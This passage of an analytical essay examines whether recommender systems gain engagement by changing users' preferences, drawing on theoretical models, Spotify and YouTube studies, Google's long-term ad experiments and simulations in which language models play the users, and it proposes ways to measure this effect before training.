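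Dean and Morgenstern prove something similar for their own model. Their recommender sees only noisy ratings and knows of two items, one that the user likes and one that the user dislikes. It picks one at random, shows it for a trial period and adds up the ratings. If the total is positive, it keeps showing that item; otherwise it switches to the other for good. It learns nothing about the user except which item to keep showing, yet its expected loss grows only logarithmically with the length of the interaction, because the user's preferences adjust to that item. They observe that these dynamics reward a recommender for learning very little about people and changing them instead.

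### Scarce articles and short visits

Uneven supply gives users different best attainable engagement even if they react to articles in the same way. Suppose that the site always has a fresh L article but has a fresh R article only half the time. An L fan yields 0.8 per recommendation. An R fan yields 0.8 when there is an R article and 0.2 when there isn't, for an average of 0.5. This is coupling, because best attainable engagement counts only available items, but it comes from the catalogue and not from the users' psychology.

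If an R fan converts after ten L articles in a row, conversion increases the site's total reward in any interaction longer than 20 steps. Half of those L articles lose the site no reward, because it had no R article to show at those steps. The site could get the same 0.3 per step without changing anyone's preferences by publishing more R articles. A larger catalogue may not remove the link between preference and reward when that link comes from how people respond, as in the opinion model, which assumes that extreme readers click more.

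Differences in how long people stay have a similar effect. If each L fan returns for another recommendation with probability 0.95 and each R fan with probability 0.9, L fans see 20 recommendations on average and click 16 times, while R fans see 10 and click 8 times. Converting an R fan then increases expected clicks if it takes at most eight steps. If unwelcome articles lowered R fans' return probability to 0.7 during the conversion, converting them would increase expected clicks only if it took one or two steps.

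Users can also leave without anyone's preferences changing, as many did in the news environment. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses two groups of users with fixed preferences. The recommender assigns each visitor to a group by applying the same simple rule to everyone's recorded features. Visitors come back more often if it classifies them correctly and less often if it doesn't. If the two groups have similar features and one group's share of the users is above a threshold, the rule increasingly suits that group and the other disappears. In one example, where the threshold is 35%, the second group leaves entirely when the first makes up half of the users, but both stay when the first makes up a quarter. If the features separate the groups well enough, both stay whatever their shares. Shashidhar and colleagues also prove that the two groups can't both disappear.

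The recommender only reduces its current errors, and it loses the second group's visits as a result, without planning to. As in the news environment, whether that counts as a gain depends on whether one scores averages or totals.

Shashidhar and colleagues fitted the model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, and it predicted that listeners with niche tastes would gradually leave. In the logs, close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music went 30 days without using the service, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. That matches the prediction, but people with niche tastes may also leave for reasons unrelated to recommendations, such as too little niche music in the catalogue.

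Finally, a designer can reward the change in preferences itself. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) derives the best policy for a system whose stated goal is to increase the share of users who prefer item 1. The system should show item 1 to users who already prefer it only if they accept it more often than they reject item 2. If they accept item 1 in 80% of cases and reject item 2 in 90%, the system should keep showing them item 2, which they like less. Such a system steers users even if they all engage equally, because its goal doesn't include engagement.

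### Simulated and deduced

The figures for L fans and R fans all follow from the stated click rates. Existing models come close to each case but do not isolate it.

| Condition that fails | Closest existing model | What remains a deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Each user can get a different item | Sprenger and colleagues' shared recommendation, which does best when users agree | That a trained recommender would give up clicks to make users alike |
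| The recommender knows the preferences | Dean and Morgenstern's proof about committing to an item after a short trial | When converting users is cheaper than learning about them |
| A best item is always available | Davidson and Ye's simulations with different numbers of stances | That a recommender would plan to move users toward better-stocked topics |
| All interactions last equally long | Ie and colleagues' sessions, which last longer for users who like high-quality topics | How much of the gain comes from changed preferences |

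The evidence is strongest for session length, the only one of the four cases where the closest model includes trained long-horizon recommenders. Davidson and Ye's results show drift rather than steering.

The L and R fans would be easy to simulate. One could train the same long-horizon learner once with all four conditions in place, then once with each condition removed in turn. Any conversions in the first run would be side effects or errors in learning. The other four runs would show which of these incentives a learner can find, including the small, one-time saving from predictable users.

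## Does engagement depend on preferences among real users?

Training a recommender on the L and R fans would show which incentives it can find, but not whether real platforms face them. That depends on whether a real person becomes more rewarding to serve when their preferences change. Most of the available data instead show whether people who already have different preferences engage different amounts.

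### What would count as evidence

To support the coupling, a study would have to show that changing a person's preferences raises the engagement a recommender can later get from that person. A difference in engagement between groups with different preferences doesn't show this. Suppose some people enjoy politics and click on the best available article with probability 0.6, while others don't and click with probability 0.2, and that neither rate depends on their views. If 80% of people with extreme views enjoy politics but only 20% of moderates do, people with extreme views will click on their best article 52% of the time and moderates 28%. A recommender that gave a moderate extreme views would still gain no clicks, because that person wouldn't enjoy politics any more than before.

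Comparing heavy users with light ones has the same problem. Heavy use may also narrow tastes, even if narrow tastes don't increase use, because someone who spends three hours a day on a platform sees more of whatever it recommends. Following the same people over time controls for differences between them that don't change. But an election can still make someone both more partisan and more interested in news for a month, without either change causing the other.

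A convincing experiment would give two randomly chosen groups different recommendations for long enough to change their preferences, and check that the preferences had changed. It would then give both groups the same recommender, one that adapts to each person, and compare their engagement. If everyone instead saw the same popular items at the end, people who had come to love opera would click less than before, even if a good opera feed would have pleased them as much as their old feed did. The experiment would then measure their response to poorly chosen items rather than c(s), the best attainable engagement.

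### Broad and narrow tastes on Spotify

On Spotify, listeners with broad tastes are more likely to stay, whereas several of the simulations reward a recommender for narrowing its users' tastes. For *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million listeners in July 2019. They represented each song as a point in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often share playlists lie close together. They classed listeners as specialists if their songs clustered tightly and as generalists if their songs were spread out.

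They also checked the status of tens of millions of July 2018 Spotify users a year later. The table gives percentage points above or below the average for all users.

| Outcome after one year | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Left, least active subscribers | +30 | +5 |
| Left, highly active subscribers | +3 | −7 |
| Started paying, most active free users | +3 | +38 |

Each row compares people who played similar numbers of songs, so the gap isn't just a difference between heavy and light users. If broad tastes cause people to stay, a recommender that maximizes total listening over several years would gain by broadening tastes, the opposite of what happens in most of the simulations. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, because a person who loves music may both listen widely and keep a subscription. They add that a direct experiment would be difficult because "diverse"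 listening can be anything from a well-chosen mixture to random songs, so a simple intervention might test the wrong thing.

How broadly a person listens is fairly stable. Diversity scores from July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with those from the next month and 0.56 with those from a year later. Measuring only a single month adds noise, which is probably much of the reason the first correlation isn't closer to 1. Dividing 0.56 by 0.72 suggests that the correlation over the year would have been nearly 0.8 without that noise. People whose listening did become more diverse relied less on algorithmic playlists and radio, and more on music they had chosen themselves.

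The same paper includes a randomized test whose results seem to favour specialists. For a week, Spotify varied how it ranked songs in seven playlists, one per decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, for 540,000 users of its free service. Specialists played 25.66% more songs, and generalists 10.03% more, when Spotify ranked songs by similarity to the listener's taste rather than by popularity.

These are percentage gains, so they don't show which group played more. If popular songs got 10 plays from a specialist and 12 from a generalist, the better ranking would raise those to 12.6 and 13.2, and the generalist would still play more. The test also randomized the ranking, not the breadth of anyone's taste. It does show that a poor match loses more plays with specialists. Another result suggests that specialists are also easier to predict. When a neural network trained on past listening replaced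 the similarity ranking, specialists skipped 9.76% fewer songs, while generalists skipped 0.90% more. This fits the part of Russell's argument about how easily a system can infer people's preferences, but easier prediction gives a recommender much less reason to change those preferences than a lasting difference in engagement would.

### A podcast experiment

Another Spotify study found that engagement rose while listening became narrower. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. A neural network used each person's music history to choose the treatment group's podcasts. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age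 group, gender and country.

Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.90%. Among people who played at least one podcast, it lowered the diversity of the categories they played, measured by Shannon entropy, by 11.51%. Shannon entropy is zero for someone who plays only one category and rises as listening spreads more evenly over several.

It would be easy to conclude that narrower listeners are worth more to Spotify, but the two changes happened largely in different people. The number of people who played any podcast rose by 36.33%, more than the number of streams did, so the average podcast listener in the treatment group played about 5% fewer. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either set of recommendations. Personalization lowered their entropy by 0.070, about a tenth of the difference between playing one category and splitting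 time evenly between two. They streamed 0.082 fewer podcasts each. The extra streams came from people who would otherwise have played none. (The estimate relies on age, gender and account age to work out who would have listened anyway, so it is less secure than the overall result.)

The recommendations also increased streams from outside the home screen by 10.47% and reduced the diversity of those streams by 3.31%. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. But people may simply have discovered a podcast on the shelf and gone back to it through their library or the search box.

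Later work at Spotify found a similar trade-off in music. *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms* (Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of recommender trained for user satisfaction and found that gains in satisfaction came with less diversity. This again compares recommenders rather than the same listeners before and after a change of taste. A recommender that matches people's tastes well will often show them a narrow selection, even if those tastes never change.

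### Partisan audiences on YouTube

The evidence on extreme users mostly concerns politics on YouTube. In the late 2010s, people who watched far-right channels were more engaged than the average news viewer, which fits opinion models in which extreme users click more. But they were a small and stable share of the news audience, most of which watched mainstream and largely centrist sources. Viewers of political videos also tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they already had these preferences when they came to YouTube.

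*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022) gives a more specific reason to expect this. It combined people's viewing records with survey measures of their racial and gender resentment, and separated the recommendations they saw by whether they already subscribed to the channel. If resentful people seek out extremist channels and watch them heavily, resentment could explain the whole difference in engagement. Someone without that resentment who was steered into nominally supporting the same politics might not become a heavy viewer.

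Other researchers have tried to separate what YouTube recommends from what people choose. *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022) found that recommendations pushed real users into mild ideological echo chambers. By the end of data collection, liberals and conservatives were receiving different recommendations, but the difference was small.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared real users with bots. Each bot first watched what a user had watched, then followed only YouTube's recommendations. The difference between the bot's later viewing and the user's shows how the user's own choices affected what they watched. They found that the recommendations led, on average, to more moderate videos than the users picked for themselves.

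If YouTube had been steering people toward extreme views to increase watch time, we would expect the opposite result, so this is some evidence against steering in that direction. It is much weaker evidence about coupling, because a bot has no opinions to change and no later engagement to measure. A recommender that doesn't plan ahead might also suggest moderate videos even if extremists would watch more, and a platform may demote extreme videos for reasons unrelated to engagement.

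### Whether recommendations change opinions

Even if extreme users are more rewarding to serve, a recommender can profit from this only if it can make people more extreme. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recommendations have this effect in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Participants watched videos on a site built to look like YouTube, and the researchers controlled how partisan the recommendations were. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered surveys about their views.

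The altered recommendations substantially changed what people watched, but Liu and colleagues detected no polarizing effect on attitudes from more partisan recommendations. Real viewers therefore seem much harder to polarize than many simulated ones. In the user-tampering simulation, for example, 11 articles are enough to nearly double a partisan reader's click rate.

Twenty-three minutes is a short time compared with years of daily use, and small effects may accumulate. Someone's taste in videos could also change while their answers to policy questions stay the same, and the change in taste is what matters for a recommender. The experiments didn't test whether people whose views had changed would have watched more later.

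Field experiments avoid the artificial setting by studying people's ordinary use of a platform. When researchers nudged YouTube's algorithm toward news, people watched more of it without becoming less engaged with YouTube. This shows that a recommender can change what people watch with little loss of engagement. In surveys, their political participation, the accuracy of their beliefs and their hostility toward opponents didn't measurably change, so the experiment can't show how a change in political views would have affected engagement.

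### Ads that change later clicks

The clearest evidence that past exposure changes a person's later engagement comes from advertising. Google ran long experiments on "ads blindness" and "sightedness", meaning changes in people's inclination to click on ads. In an ordinary A/B test, changes in the users are hard to separate from the immediate effect of showing them different ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this by adding a final "post-period" in which both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw earlier.

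The drawback is that nobody learns the result until the end, often after several months. A second design gives results along the way. One group sees the new version of the ads every day. Each day, the experimenters also draw a fresh group from a large pool of people who nearly always see the old version, and show them the new version for that day only. The two groups then see the same ads on the same day but have different histories. (The experiments followed browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people.)

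Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that changes in people's willingness to click on ads were driven by the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on before, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were. People who had seen better ads became more willing to click. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, following roughly exponential curves.

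So a form of coupling exists among real users, and it was large enough to affect Google's decisions. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effects of showing an ad. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although more ads would have brought in more money in the short term. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

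This resembles the chocolate and kale model more than the models of polarization. People probably changed how much they trusted ads to be worth clicking, not which products or topics they liked. The profitable policy was to show them fewer, better ads. The experiments therefore support the general idea that a system can gain by changing the people it serves, but not the assumption that narrow or extreme tastes are the profitable ones.

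They also don't quite measure the best attainable engagement, because the same policy chooses everyone's ads at the end. If one group had come to prefer a kind of ad that this policy rarely showed, the group's measured engagement would have been lower than it could have been under a different policy.

Spotify's podcast experiment happened to include something close to a post-period, from May to July 2019, when both groups saw podcasts on the home screen about equally often. If two weeks of personalized recommendations had made people more rewarding to serve, the treatment group should have kept streaming more. Instead, the differences in streams and diversity shrank quickly, and in some cases disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that short exposure doesn't seem to affect long-term listening by changing what people look for.

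This counts against a strong and lasting effect, but the test was weak. Spotify hid the shelf from users once they had played a podcast, so they stopped seeing its recommendations. Podcasts were also less prominent on the home screen afterwards, which left fewer chances for a difference between the two groups to appear.

A platform could use Google's design for recommended content, with a recommender that adapts to each person in the post-period, but it would need a very large sample. If the earlier recommendations changed the preferences of an extra 2% of one group, and each of those people then clicked 10% more, average clicks would differ between the groups by only 0.2%. If the standard deviation of clicks between people equals the average, an experiment would need about four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.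 Large platforms have enough users for that, but outside researchers could rarely run such an experiment.

### Long-horizon recommenders in use

Coupling creates an incentive to steer users only if the recommender plans ahead or if an outside process, such as repeated A/B testing, selects for long-term results. In their 2026 tutorial, De Pasquale and colleagues write that reinforcement learning methods for recommendation "remain largely experimental" and that few production systems use them yet. The standard design still uses neural networks to predict how likely a person is to engage with each item and shows the highest-scoring items. Researchers are trying to optimize for satisfaction or retention instead, but sparse data and delayed feedback make this difficult.

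Carroll and colleagues were less cautious in 2022, when they described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend. The two accounts are compatible, because a few very large platforms can experiment with a method long before most of the industry adopts it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists recommendation among the fields where companies have deployed reinforcement learning, but describes the evidence on real deployments as narrower than the research literature.

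YouTube has tested such recommenders on live traffic, reportedly with changes in watch time of less than one percent. On a platform of that size, even half a percent is a lot of viewing. But the figure doesn't show whether the recommender changed anyone's preferences. A gain of 0.8% could come entirely from choosing better videos for people whose tastes stayed the same. It could also combine a 2% gain from users whose tastes had changed with a 1.2% loss from the unpopular recommendations that changed them. And if all tastes were equally rewarding to the recommender, it could change them a lot without affecting watch time.

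The length of the test also matters. In the example where conversion takes three steps, steering yields fewer clicks than matching until the eighth step. A company that ended its test before then would reject the steering policy without knowing that it might have yielded more clicks later. A post-period, in which both groups get the same recommender, would be more informative than a longer test. If the groups' choices still differed, the earlier recommendations had probably changed people's preferences. A remaining difference in total watch time would suggest that the changed users were worth more or less than before.

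Rawat also says that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators, which is a practical reason to worry about coupling in simulated users. If a company trains a recommender on simulated users who become more profitable as their tastes narrow, it could deploy a policy that pushes real people toward narrower tastes. The policy might do this even if the company gained nothing from it, because the recommender would have learned in the simulator that narrowing tastes increases reward.

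### Users played by language models

Many recent simulations replace hand-written click formulas with a language model that plays the user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the larger examples, which simulates 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys and games. A language model reads each real customer's Amazon history and writes a first-person profile of that customer's interests, habits and reasons for buying. In each of 15 cycles, the simulated customer picks one item from a list of recommendations, and the researchers then retrain the recommender on everyone's choices. Every few cycles, the language model updates the profile based on what the customer has picked.

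The study compares two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each product as a short sequence of codes and recommend products by generating those codes. The generative recommenders generally kept showing people a wider range of products, and different customers' recommendations became similar more slowly. The codes still became more concentrated over time. Codes derived from customers' purchases concentrated more than codes derived from product descriptions, and larger models kept more variety.

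Each customer in these simulations must pick exactly one item per cycle, so the office simulation produces 75,000 choices and the toy simulation 300,000, whatever the recommenders show. If the reward were the number of choices, all preferences would be equally profitable, as they would be in the simulation that copied daily purchase counts from real Amazon data. The narrowing that Yang and colleagues found is therefore evidence about how recommenders behave when they keep retraining on their own results, but it doesn't show that customers with narrower preferences are worth more.

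Engagement could easily depend on preferences again if the customers were free to buy nothing. A language model will probably accept more offers when its profile describes a passionate collector than when it describes a practical shopper. Language models have also learned from text in which fans and partisans usually respond most eagerly, and simulated users may reproduce that pattern even if real users on a given platform don't follow it. Customers with long purchase histories may also get more detailed and enthusiastic profiles, which would make a difference between heavy and light buyers look like an effect of preferences.

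The profile updates could also introduce this coupling without the modellers intending it. A customer who has to pick something from a list of board games 15 times will have a record full of board games. When the language model summarizes that record, it may describe a keen board-game player, although the customer never had the chance to refuse. If a later version of the simulation allowed refusals, this customer might buy more than before, and a recommender would then gain from having narrowed the customer's choices.

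Checking a simulator against real choices doesn't necessarily detect this. *Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on real feedback from eight domains, including films, books and news. The model reads a description of a person and their history, then has to pick from a short list the item the person chose. Stronger models did better, and fine-tuning a small model on real feedback improved it considerably. On a news dataset, though, much larger models still beat the fine-tuned one.

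In this test, the probabilities of choosing the items on a list always add up to 1, so every simulated user engages exactly once per list. The real item is always among the options. Most of the datasets don't record what else the person saw, so Wei and colleagues had to construct the lists. A simulator could get every answer right and still be badly wrong about how often people ignore a whole list. It could also predict current choices well but get the effect of a change in preferences wrong, because the test doesn't follow people through such a change.

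### Measuring the coupling before training

A modeller can check whether a simulation is coupled without training a recommender. The modeller chooses a range of preference states, including ones that recommendations might produce. For each state, they switch off the preference dynamics, so that the simulated user stays in that state, and search for the items that get the most engagement. This gives an estimate of c(s). In the opinion models where extreme users click more, this check would have revealed the coupling before any training.

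The search should use the catalogue the recommender will have, since a state may yield less engagement just because few items suit it. If session length depends on what the user sees, the modeller should compare the best totals for whole sessions instead of the best click rates. The search should also have access to each user's preferences, because the aim is to measure how much engagement the user could yield, not how hard those preferences are to infer.

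Random variation in responses can produce a false difference in profitability between users. Suppose every suitable item has a true click rate of 0.5 and the modeller tries each one 100 times. The best observed rate will average about 0.61 for a user with 50 suitable items and about 0.56 for a user with five. Users with more suitable items would then appear more profitable even though they aren't. The modeller can avoid this by using the first trials only to pick the best item, then estimating its click rate from new trials.

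The result also means that the average gain per step from steering can't exceed the variation in c(s). If that variation is large enough to matter, the modeller can train the same recommender again on a decoupled version and check whether it still steers its users.

When language models play the users, the states are pieces of text and can't be completely listed. The modeller can still compare profiles that differ only in what the person likes, such as a casual fan of jigsaws and a casual fan of board games, and give both the option to refuse everything. The modeller could also compare each user's original profile with the one the simulation has produced after 15 cycles, freezing the profile and memory in both cases. If users accept more of their best items under the later profiles, the updates have made them more rewarding to serve. Testing 20 profiles on 50 items, 100 times each, takes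 100,000 responses from the language model, which is between the numbers of choices in Yang and colleagues' two simulations.

A simulation that fails this check may still be realistic, since real users' engagement may also depend on their preferences. But the modeller would have to justify a specific number, such as a 20% rise in clicks when a moderate becomes a partisan. A platform could compare that number with the change among real users in a post-period.
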